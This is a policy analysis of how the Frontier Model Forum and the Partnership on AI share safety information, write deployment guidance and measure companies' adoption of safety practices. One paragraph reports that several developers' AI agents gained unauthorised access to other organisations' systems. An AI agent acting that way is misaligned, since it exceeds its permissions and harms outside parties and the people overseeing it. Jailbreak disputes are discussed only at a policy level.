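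The Frontier Model Forum bases several recommendations on this distinction. It says governments should define reportable incidents precisely, with input from the companies that will have to report them, and tie the definition to specific thresholds or harms. Governments should also allow enough time for proper analysis, and build the capacity to respond to reports as they introduce the duty to make them. Participation in a voluntary channel should not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum thinks near misses and other less serious events belong mainly in voluntary channels.

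Most of this is sensible, but the recommendations on reporting would also reduce the burden on the Forum's members, because a narrow definition and a long deadline would mean fewer and later reports. The Forum is concerned that a company can't give a reliable account of the cause within a few days. This is not a good argument against early notice, because a government could require a brief notice at once and a full analysis later. The recommendation on voluntary channels should be extended so that telling competitors about an incident neither creates a duty to report it nor removes an existing one. Otherwise a company could describe a serious incident as a near miss, discuss it privately with five other firms and not inform the government.

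Two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum presented it at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Forum stated in its slides that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its channel therefore complements government oversight but can't replace it.

Meserole's written testimony in June was similar. He advised policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new institutions, and to favour meaningful, actionable information over volume. The channels he cited were the Forum's agreement, individual companies' voluntary arrangements with the US government, and the sharing centres that already serve industries such as banking. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes his spoken remarks, in which he said that he was not there to advocate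 particular policies. His preference for existing channels is nonetheless a policy position that favours the Forum. It may well be right, since trust between security teams takes years to build, but the Forum had given Congress little evidence of how well its own channel worked.

### Evidence from outside

The clearest outside confirmation that companies use the channel is Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), which reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. This is when a developer trains its own model on a rival's outputs without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

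This makes it very unlikely that the agreement exists only on paper. It is weaker evidence of cooperation on safety, because the companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. US officials think such copying costs American AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Meserole argued that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, so the commercial and safety motives overlap. Still, the companies' cooperation against a common competitor is little evidence that any of them would quickly admit to a flaw in its own product.

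The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was a harder test. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities like the jailbreak Amazon found, yet Amazon took its concerns to US officials. It is unclear whether Amazon also sent its findings through the Forum. If it did, the channel failed to settle a disagreement about their severity, and the Forum's later scale for rating jailbreaks may help with that. If it did not, a member bypassed the channel in the most important known case of one member finding a jailbreak in another's model.

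Newport recounts in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. There is no public record of whether they warned the other members first. Such warnings would have been within the agreement's scope, which includes model autonomy, and would have been valuable because companies that build similar agents and test them in similar ways may have the same weaknesses. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and the public learned the scale of the problem from a news report rather than from the Forum.

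### How aviation and banking compare

The Forum's May brief mentions aviation as an industry AI can learn from. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

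The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA regularly publishes how many arrive. These totals show that people use the system, but they do not measure how safe flying is, since a rise could mean either more danger or more willingness to report. Anyone can read the reports to see what kinds of problems people submit.

Aviation also has a solution to the difficulty the Forum described. People can report near misses without much fear of punishment, while accidents go to investigators under separate, mandatory rules. The organisation that receives the voluntary reports is neither an airline nor the regulator. The Forum, by contrast, is run by the companies that send and receive the warnings.

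Banking has a closer equivalent in FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the industry set up in 1999. Like the Forum's members, its members compete with one another, pay for the organisation and exchange threat information in confidence. However, FS-ISAC has several thousand member firms, so a small bank can receive a warning from a very large one. A small AI developer gets no such benefit from the Forum's channel until it admits outsiders.

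The Forum has only six participants, so it has more difficulty keeping contributors anonymous than either of these systems does. A published count of biological jailbreaks might let a well-informed reader guess which company had reported them. A single annual total for all three categories would carry much less of this risk. The Forum could also publish the number of members that contributed, the median number of days between finding a problem and sharing it, and the proportion of warnings that led a recipient to change a model or safeguard. The last figure would be the most informative, because a company can receive a large repository of jailbreaks and never test its models against it.

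## How the Partnership on AI writes guidance and checks its uptake

The Partnership drafts its guidance with a much wider mix of people than the Forum, whose working groups bring together company staff and invited experts. It also publishes more than the Forum about what companies do after the guidance is issued. It has required some organisations to write about their own conduct, and since 2025 it has assessed AI developers itself.

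### Who writes the text

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 Partnership report by Pratt and Tanjaya, gives the fullest account of the Partnership's working method. The report covers what companies disclose about their models after release. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and they include frontier models and many weaker ones.

After consulting a steering committee of policy experts, the Partnership formed a working group of 18 organisations. About 11 were businesses, including Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, two law firms and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. The others included the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (an Argentine civil-rights group) and the African Content Moderators Union. Businesses made up a much larger share of the group than of the Partnership's membership.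 One likely reason is that a large company can more easily spare someone for months of meetings.

The Partnership sent out a questionnaire, received 13 responses, and held four working-group sessions and a workshop. Its staff then wrote a draft, and contributors made over 100 comments on it. The staff accepted the vast majority of the comments but kept the final say. It is unclear whose comments they rejected.

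From January 2022 to January 2023, the Partnership worked with more than 50 organisations on an earlier text, a framework for synthetic media (images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered). A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and the public could comment. In *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Partnership calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the wording. It deliberately limited policymakers' role.

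The Partnership's staff control the wording, so no single participating company can veto a recommendation, and the Partnership can recommend practices that no large developer yet follows. But helping with a text does not commit a company to following it. The 2025 report lists a Meta employee in its acknowledgements, for example, but this does not show whether he supported its recommendations.

### Advice that depends on the model

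The Partnership on AI's main text on advanced models is *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It came out in October 2023 and was open for public comment until 15 January 2024. The guidance website gives each developer a checklist based on their answers to a few questions.

The developer first picks one of three types of model. A specialised model does one narrow job, such as generating music, and has little potential for harm. The middle type includes ordinary chatbots, coding assistants, video generators and some scientific models. A frontier model significantly advances the state of the art. A developer who is unsure should choose the more capable type.

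The developer then picks one of four types of release. Under open access, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Under restricted access, people use the model through the company's website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), so the company can monitor and limit what they do. The other two types are a research release and closed development, in which only staff and a few outside testers have access. A company that makes a major update, such as adding video to a text model, should go through the guidance again.

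The Partnership on AI sets longer checklists for more capable and more widely available models. The longest, with all 22 of its guidelines, is for a frontier model under restricted release, but only ten guidelines apply to a specialised model under open release. The shorter list has no guideline on outside evaluation and treats monitoring after release as optional. Open release gives the company least control, but the Partnership advised developers to start frontier models with staged or restricted access until they had demonstrated adequate safeguards.

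This approach spares the maker of a music generator most of the work that a frontier developer should do, but the boundaries between the types are outdated. One of the four signs of a frontier model is that it can take actions directly in the real world. Few products could do this in 2023, but AI agents are now common. The question on the website is whether "any" of the signs apply, so taken literally, a small model that books restaurant tables would get all 22 guidelines.

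Many public commenters asked the Partnership to look beyond the companies that train models. In November 2024 it published an expanded version of its guidance, with advice for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, and with separate checklists for three common situations. This appears to be the current version. The Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* lists no replacement from September 2025 to October 2026, and its publications from that period deal more with outside assurance, AI agents and the effects of AI on workers. The guidance website still gives Bard as an example of a chatbot, although Google renamed it Gemini in early 2024. Two years is a long time to leave the definition of a frontier model unchanged in guidance that the Partnership designed to evolve with the technology.

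### The checklist for a frontier model under restricted release

Each guideline has baseline practices, which the Partnership on AI suggests as a minimum, and most also have recommended practices that go further.

Under the guidance, the company should write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, setting out its planned training data, tests and safety evaluations. It should forecast what the model will be able to do, start on a smaller scale, and correct the forecast as it tests each version. It should also look for weaknesses that would let someone steal or manipulate the model, and set up a body such as an independent safety board, with rules on when not to release a model. The recommended tier adds a written argument for why the model is safe enough to develop at all. This early planning is one of the more original parts of the guidance, because developers normally describe their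 safety tests when they release a model, when outsiders can't tell which tests they planned and then dropped.

Six guidelines apply before release. The company should test the model itself, using reviewers from fields such as ethics and social science as well as security, and should commission red-teaming from independent experts and from people the model may affect. Unless publication would be dangerous, it should publish a list of "key ingredients", which can include the model's size, its computing power and the approach to its training data. It should also give outside evaluators enough access, computing resources and time to do their work, though the Partnership did not specify how many weeks or what kind of access would be enough. Two years later, the Forum instead advised giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary.

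After release, the company should watch for misuse, give outsiders a secure way to report incidents, and notify regulators and partners of critical ones. It should also set written criteria for restricting, suspending or permanently retiring the model. The minimum is much weaker for transparency reports, where the company need only join efforts to agree on a format. Regularly publishing figures on usage and rule-breaking is in the recommended tier.

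The remaining seven guidelines apply throughout the model's life:

- give third parties enough information to audit the model and its data;
- pay the people who label data and check outputs more than their local living wage;
- assess the effects on human rights before release;
- provide channels for users' feedback;
- monitor and report environmental costs;
- provide ways to mark synthetic media;
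- set thresholds for warning the public about severe effects on jobs.

The Forum's general texts on frontier safety do not cover most of these subjects. The living-wage guideline is also easier to check than much of what the Forum has written, because an outsider could compare a contractor's pay with a published estimate of living costs.

The Partnership's checklist covers weapons and cyberattacks in much less detail than the Forum's material does. It includes looking for dangerous capabilities, but it sets no capability thresholds and does not match protections to levels of danger. Three of its guidelines on finding and evaluating risks list the Forum as a body that can help develop the methods. A company that wanted detailed advice on testing a model for biological risk would therefore need the Forum's briefs as well.

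The guidance has no list of signatories. A company can follow part of it without telling anyone, or may already do most of it for other reasons. In 2023 the Partnership planned to form a group that would apply the guidance and publish case examples or analysis each year. The Partnership had just started something similar for synthetic media.

### A duty to publish case studies

Organisations join the synthetic media framework as "supporters". Meedan, a technology non-profit that joined after the launch in February 2023, lists ten initial supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Each supporter agreed to contribute a case study or analysis every year on how the framework applies in practice.

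The framework gives separate advice to people who build the technology, create media with it or distribute the results. Builders should make it possible to tell where media came from. Creators should explain how they obtained consent from the people they depict, with exceptions for art and satire, and should disclose synthetic elements that would change how an audience understands the work. Distributors should label synthetic media that they confidently detect. The Partnership on AI compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and says it will not audit or certify anyone.

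All 18 supporters eventually met the duty to publish a case study, but none kept to the original timetable, since the Partnership on AI's website lists only one from each. Ten published in March 2024 and five in November 2024, and the Partnership counts the last three, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, among its work for 2025. The Partnership also wrote one itself, about elections. About 13 of the 18 supporters' case studies concern the supporter's own products or decisions. The rest mostly analyse a wider problem or somebody else's work, as expected from campaigners and researchers who do not make synthetic media.

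Some of the cases explain a difficult decision in detail. The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC both considered using AI to hide an interviewee's identity. The BBC replaced the person's face with a synthetic one. According to the Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), CBC decided against the technique because the software supplier had not taken enough responsibility for preventing harm. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, described how it stopped customers from creating misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency, instead of leaving the problem to social media platforms.

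The cases also showed how much some supporters depend on others. The dating app Bumble and TikTok said they could identify AI images more easily if the makers of image generators embedded reliable signs of origin. Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL·E did this with C2PA, a shared technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Bumble pointed out that the standard would work reliably only with support from the whole industry. This is a good argument for bringing builders and distributors into the same group, because neither can solve the problem alone.

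The second round looked at labels that audiences can see. The Partnership on AI (2024) reported that supporters had trouble distinguishing AI-edited media from AI-generated media, and that audiences could tire of labels. Meta described how it changed its labels after user feedback. Researchers at Stanford concluded that labels do little about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, whose harm does not depend on whether viewers think it is real.

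The framework's effect on what supporters did is less clear. The Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) says that a dating app got better at confirming that profiles were real, that a newsroom better understood how AI risks fitted its existing standards, and that a human rights organisation could explain more clearly how artists should obtain consent. Only the first is plainly a change in practice, and the Partnership gives no figures for it. The Partnership also says, in *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, a page that summarises other cases too, that its framework guided Adobe when it built disclosure into Firefly. But the framework cites C2PA as an existing standard, so Adobe might well have done the same without the framework.

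Each supporter also wrote its own account, so it had little reason to choose an embarrassing subject. The Partnership was fairly open about this weakness after the first round. Some supporters had given real examples of borderline content, while others had only acknowledged that creativity and safety can conflict. The Partnership concluded that voluntary case studies would probably not be enough to get such decisions published widely and regularly, and that voluntary commitments should complement government regulation rather than replace it.

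### Measuring the developers

The Partnership itself assesses developers in its transparency reports. The first edition examined what 12 developers disclosed about the effects of their models after release. Pratt and Tanjaya chose this subject because companies already had fairly settled ways of documenting a model before release, such as model cards, but said little about what happened once people used it.

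They divided the subject into four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing feedback from users. They split these into 18 smaller processes, such as publishing usage by country or telling users what happens to a complaint. For 17 of the 18, they searched public information as of November 2024 to see how many of the 12 developers had adopted each one. More than six adopters counted as high adoption, four to six as medium, and one to three as low. Partial efforts could also count as low adoption. Others could carry out the remaining process, surveying users, without the developers.

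Eight processes had low adoption, four had medium adoption, and only two had high adoption: telling users how to give feedback, and announcing funds or staff for work on social effects. No developer had tools for sharing activity logs with trusted researchers, tracked its models' outputs through watermarks or similar identifiers, or systematically reported AI incidents to an outside body. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback they could use to train models.

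A rating shows how many companies do something, not how well they do it. Two developers that both monitor for abuse count equally, even if one catches nearly all of it and the other very little. A search of public documents could also miss good work that a company does in private, so Pratt and Tanjaya asked all 12 developers to check the findings and supply more information. Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI did not reply.

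The second edition appeared on 29 April 2026. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists its 13 developers: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek were new, while Inflection and the research project BigCode were no longer included. The Partnership kept the four practices, increased the number of processes to 19 and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

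In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the Partnership on AI also changed what it rated, giving one rating for the progress of "practice leaders" since 2025 and another for the rest of the field.

| Practice | Adoption of its processes, November 2024 | Progress of leaders, 2025–2026 | Progress of the rest, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | 2 none, 2 low, 1 unrated | Significant | Limited or moderate |
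| Research on social effects | 3 low, 1 medium, 1 high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations | 1 none, 1 low, 2 medium | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | 2 low, 1 medium, 1 high | Moderate | Moderate |

The Partnership's summary contains two versions of the ratings, which differ on how far the rest of the field has progressed on usage information. More importantly, the first edition measured how common a practice was, while the second measured how much companies had improved. A company that had published good figures for years might therefore show much less progress than one that started from nothing. The two editions also covered different sets of developers, so comparing them cannot establish that adoption rose by a particular amount.

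The clearest improvement is in usage information. In the first edition, Pratt and Tanjaya found little of it apart from early work by Anthropic, which analysed a million conversations with its Claude models without exposing individual users. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI all said they did not share usage data outside their companies. By 2026 the Partnership could report that the public had more information than ever on how people use AI and on its possible effects on jobs.

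Incident reporting has improved least outside the leading companies. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers volunteer information on security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety problems. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level jobs. However, they have not published research on the abuse of workers or on how they source labour, even though the Partnership's deployment guidance has included fair treatment of data workers since 2023.

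Environmental reporting remains inconsistent. In the first edition, only BigCode, IBM and Meta gave information on all three of computing power, energy and carbon emissions, while Microsoft disclosed only its computing power. In 2026 the Partnership still found that companies measured these in different ways, so their figures were hard to compare.

Once people can download an open model, its developer may have no way to see what they do with it, and intrusive monitoring would defeat part of the purpose of releasing it. A low score for Meta or the Allen Institute for AI may therefore reflect this difficulty as much as unwillingness to disclose. Companies that run a model on their own servers have less excuse for a low score.

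The Partnership also objected to the growing number of commitments and laws under which companies disclose information only in private. The Forum's exchange of threat information is an example, though the Partnership did not name it. The risk that publishing threat information would help attackers may justify keeping it private, but that risk is no reason to withhold a breakdown of what people use a model for.

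### Breadth without sanctions

Seven of the 13 developers in the 2026 edition are partners of the Partnership: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. All except the Allen Institute are businesses, so they also help to fund the Partnership. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute helped with the method through staff in the working group for the first edition, and contributors could comment on the draft. These developers know what data a developer can realistically collect, but they could also steer the assessment away from practices they would rather not adopt.

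The Partnership on AI says its partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". Its rules on earmarked gifts, board seats and the directors' role in projects should make it hard for one company to get an unwelcome sentence removed, but they do less to stop staff from choosing a gentler method in the first place.

The reports contain some evidence that the Partnership is independent of its funders. It rated many practices low or absent, and wrote that companies had made significant progress only where it suited their business. But the ratings are presented gently. The headline results in both editions describe groups of developers, whereas *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives each company a score. In the first edition, evidence on individual companies was in an annex or a linked spreadsheet, and the four companies that did not reply appeared only in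 a side note to the appendix. That edition set target dates of September 2025, March 2026 and March 2027 for governments to build up their monitoring of AI, but none for companies to publish anything.

OpenAI did not reply to a request to check facts about itself, although it was a partner and one of its employees sat on the Partnership's board at around that time. Anthropic, which is not on the Partnership's list of partners, did reply and supplied the report's best example of good practice. This is only one case, but it suggests that belonging to the Partnership did not create even a modest obligation to cooperate with its research.

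Wide participation affects what the Partnership asks for. The Forum's member firms would have had little reason to bring up the pay of data workers or the rights of people who appear in synthetic videos, and a group that includes unions and human rights organisations is more likely to do so. These organisations have a say in the guidance but no power over a company that ignores it, which was part of the background to Access Now's resignation in 2020.

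The Partnership has had most success with a small, specific requirement. It required synthetic media supporters to publish a case study, and all 18 did, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It could similarly require partners that develop frontier models to publish a yearly account of which deployment guidelines they follow and why they don't follow the others. The Partnership could choose the guidelines itself, so that companies don't cover only flattering subjects, and publish the results with a list of companies that didn't answer. Some companies might leave rather than accept this, and the Partnership would lose their contributions and their staff's knowledge.

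## Whether companies and governments adopted the shared practices

The Partnership's transparency reports mostly describe developers as a group, so they reveal little about whether belonging to either body makes a difference. Five outside studies score or compare individual companies, and each covers at least four of the Forum's members. In four of the five, the members do better than other companies. But several members had serious safety programmes before the Forum existed, so a fair comparison has to be between companies in a similar position.

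### Five outside measurements

The earliest evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as red-teaming, information sharing and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises, so unpublished work earned no points. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 signatories, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The Forum's six members took the top six places.

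*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure rather than safety. Its researchers, most of them at Stanford, asked 100 questions about each of 13 developers, on topics from training data sources to misuse reporting. Seven companies submitted their own answers, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also made some questions stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

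Two studies look only at frontier AI frameworks, and both cover the same 12 companies. METR updated its comparison in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but did not grade the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding, and a company that combined the best features of all 12 frameworks would still score only 54%.

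The most recent study is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six fields on the US university scale, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

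The table counts as members the six companies that belonged to the Forum in 2025, including Meta.

| Study | Evidence up to | Companies (members) | Members' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | 16 (6) | 74.4% | 40.7% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 2025 | 13 (5) | About 38 of 100 | About 42 of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | 12 (6) | 24% | 14% |
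| METR | December 2025 | 12 (6) | 8.8 of 9 elements | 6 of 9 elements |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 9 (4) | 2.07 of 4.3 | 0.64 of 4.3 |

### Why members would score higher anyway

Given the Forum's entry criteria, its members should outscore other developers even if the Forum had never published anything.

The Future of Life Institute compared four members with Mistral, xAI and three Chinese developers. It left out Amazon and Microsoft, the two members whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored lowest. Including them would probably narrow the gap between members and non-members.

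A small part of the members' lead comes from how Wang and colleagues scored the companies. They gave Amazon and Anthropic, for example, two points each for belonging to the Forum, because the Forum is a channel for sharing information about risks. Without the two questions that awarded these points, members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, so the gap falls only from 34 percentage points to 31.

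A more serious problem is that the members were among the first to sign the commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and six of them were founders or later members of the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, about half the members' average. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the evidence cutoff, which makes the contrast less striking.

Members have no such lead in transparency. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, all five scored in the middle, from Anthropic with 46 points (43 in one passage) to Meta with about 30, and all scored lower than in 2024. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, while the other five non-members averaged about 21. Customers who build products on a model have their own reasons to ask what went into it, and this seems to have influenced disclosure much more than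 the Forum has. Members did slightly better than other companies on subjects such as usage policies and monitoring, and considerably worse on training data and computing power.

The researchers also checked whether Forum members disclose the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 questions, and Amazon and Google on 82, but Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. The researchers knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

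Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and stayed a member while its results changed. Its transparency score then roughly halved, and at the end of 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) placed it among the weaker companies, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It ranked sixth of eight, below xAI. Six months later it had risen to fourth of nine, and xAI had dropped to seventh. Joining or leaving the Forum did not cause these changes.

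The figures are even less encouraging for the Partnership. IBM, a partner, scored highest on the transparency index, but Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also partners, averaged about 36, below the score of Anthropic, which is not a partner. Apple, which was an early funder of the Partnership and later supplied its chair, ranked last on the White House commitments.

### Adoption of particular practices

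The averages in the study by Wang and colleagues combine practices that the Forum has written about with many that it has not, but some of the individual questions are closer to the Forum's work. By the end of 2024, five of the six members had published the results of safety evaluations, and none of the ten other companies had. All six members had documented red-teaming by their own staff, and Nvidia was the only other company that had.

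The difference was smaller for red-teaming by outsiders. Four of the six Forum members had documented it, and so had four of the ten other companies. Amazon and Microsoft had not, although the Forum had published its definition of red teaming more than a year earlier and Microsoft had contributed a case study. A company has less control over what outsiders find, so outside testing is a better sign of effort than testing by its own employees.

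In METR's comparison, the widest gap between Forum members and other companies is in capability elicitation, which means trying hard enough during a test to bring out everything the model can do. All six members' frameworks include it, but G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is the only one of the six non-members whose framework does. The Forum had recommended such testing in its December 2024 taxonomy. The leading members were already using it, so the Forum may have passed the practice on to the slower members, or all six may have had the staff to do it.

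Companies had made little progress in adopting other practices by June 2026. The Forum had described uplift studies in December 2024, but the Future of Life Institute found that no company in the institute's index had run one on its flagship model. It also found that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations, ten months after the Forum's report on third-party assessments. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. An outside review at that stage can still protect the public, but it comes too late to catch a danger to the company's own systems.

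The clearest evidence against lasting adoption is that companies retreated from promises to pause when safeguards fall short, a practice on which the Forum had been unusually firm. In December 2025, five of the six members' frameworks had conditions for halting development, according to METR. By the following summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own, the Future of Life Institute reported. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

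Stelling and colleagues had identified this danger in the earlier texts. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each of four companies waits for the other three to stop, none of them has to. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause, so they could keep their promises without doing anything.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported large differences in the strength of companies' safeguards, including between Forum members, although stronger defences were publicly known.

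Results are mixed in the Partnership's own areas. Its guidance has asked developers since 2023 to report their environmental impact, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that ten of 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the main environmental information. Companies did much better at marking AI-generated images and audio. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the eight companies whose models generate such media averaged 83.9% on this commitment. The Partnership's framework for synthetic media recommends the practice, but a more direct explanation is that six of the eight sat on the steering committee for the C2PA standard.

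### The comparison that comes closest

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 comes fairly close to providing a good test of the Forum's influence. Such a test would compare companies that made the same promise on the same day, had not yet acted on it, and differed only in whether they belonged to the Forum. Sixteen companies promised frameworks in Seoul, and 13 of them had yet to publish one. Three of those 13 were members: Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

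All three published a framework. Of the ten others, only Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI had done so by December 2025, according to METR's list. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were not on it. Four more companies signed later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 eventual signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

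All three members published, compared with four of the ten non-members, but the numbers are small. If seven of the 13 companies had published for reasons unrelated to membership, all three members would still have been among the seven about 12% of the time.

The quality of the seven frameworks can also be compared.

| Company | Member of the Forum | METR's nine elements | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
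|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 8 | 18% |
| Meta | Yes | 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 18% |
| G42 | No | 9 | 24% |
| xAI | No | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | No | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 4 | 8% |

The three members average 19% and the four others 14.5%. This gap of less than five points is about half the gap between all members and all non-members, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the members' overall lead. The members' frameworks are more complete, covering nearly all the usual headings, but they are not much more specific about what the company will do.

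G42 matched or beat all three Forum members in the table without belonging to the Forum. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, had helped write G42's framework, which could have made the graders generous. But METR independently found all nine elements in it. A company can evidently produce a framework as good as Amazon's with help from outside the Forum. The Forum may have given its members similar help, or they may have had enough lawyers and safety researchers of their own.

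Even this comparison has weaknesses. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in the same month as the Seoul summit, so one cannot separate the effect of joining from that of the promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also among the richest companies. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM and Samsung are also wealthy, but those two may have felt that a promise about frontier models applied less to them. The Forum's most likely effect was modest. It may have helped the three companies finish a task they had already accepted and cover the standard headings.

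A better test would be whether members adopted an idea that first appeared in a Forum text. The five components of a framework came from METR and Seoul, but the term "enabling capability threshold" was the Forum's own. When Google DeepMind revised its framework a few months after the Forum proposed the term, it kept "critical capability levels". A shared term is about the easiest thing for a member to adopt, although keeping an established name has advantages for staff and readers.

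### What reached government texts

A government policy may resemble a text from the Frontier Model Forum or the Partnership on AI because the government used that text, or because both drew on the same ideas. Only a citation, or a change between drafts that follows a particular comment from one of these groups, is good evidence of influence.

The Frontier Model Forum has certainly tried to influence US standards. Its publications include four comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the government's AI testing body, which is part of NIST:

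- on NIST's draft guidance about managing the misuse of powerful models (September 2024);
- on the safety of chemical and biological AI models (December 2024);
- on the outline of a NIST standard for testing and evaluating AI (September 2025);
- on the security of AI agents (March 2026).

The Forum submitted a fifth comment, on the government's AI Action Plan, in March 2025. The comments show that the Forum had an opportunity to influence officials, but not that it changed their texts. At least two responded to something NIST had already drafted or outlined, so a later resemblance might reflect NIST's influence on the Forum. Crediting the Forum with a passage of the misuse guidance would require finding something in a later version that was missing from the first draft, that the Forum had requested, and that few others had requested. The Forum also joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium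 as a founding member in February 2024, but this barely distinguishes it, since all 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues belonged too.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, more closely resembles the Forum's guidance. The passage that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Forum's November 2024 brief also contains the basic idea of matching safeguards to capability thresholds. But the quoted passage does not cite the Forum, and METR had the idea first.

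The Code is also stricter than the Forum because it requires tiers to be measurable, so a company has less room to decide for itself what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. If the drafters did consult the Forum's work, they went further than its members had agreed to go.

California's SB 53 is closer to the Forum's approach. The 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. The thresholds may have several tiers but don't have to, and each company writes its own framework. The Forum was using the same name for these documents by June 2025, but Meta had used it that February, and the passage in the law cites neither. The important addition, which no Forum text had asked for, is a legal duty to follow the framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according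 to Stelling and colleagues.

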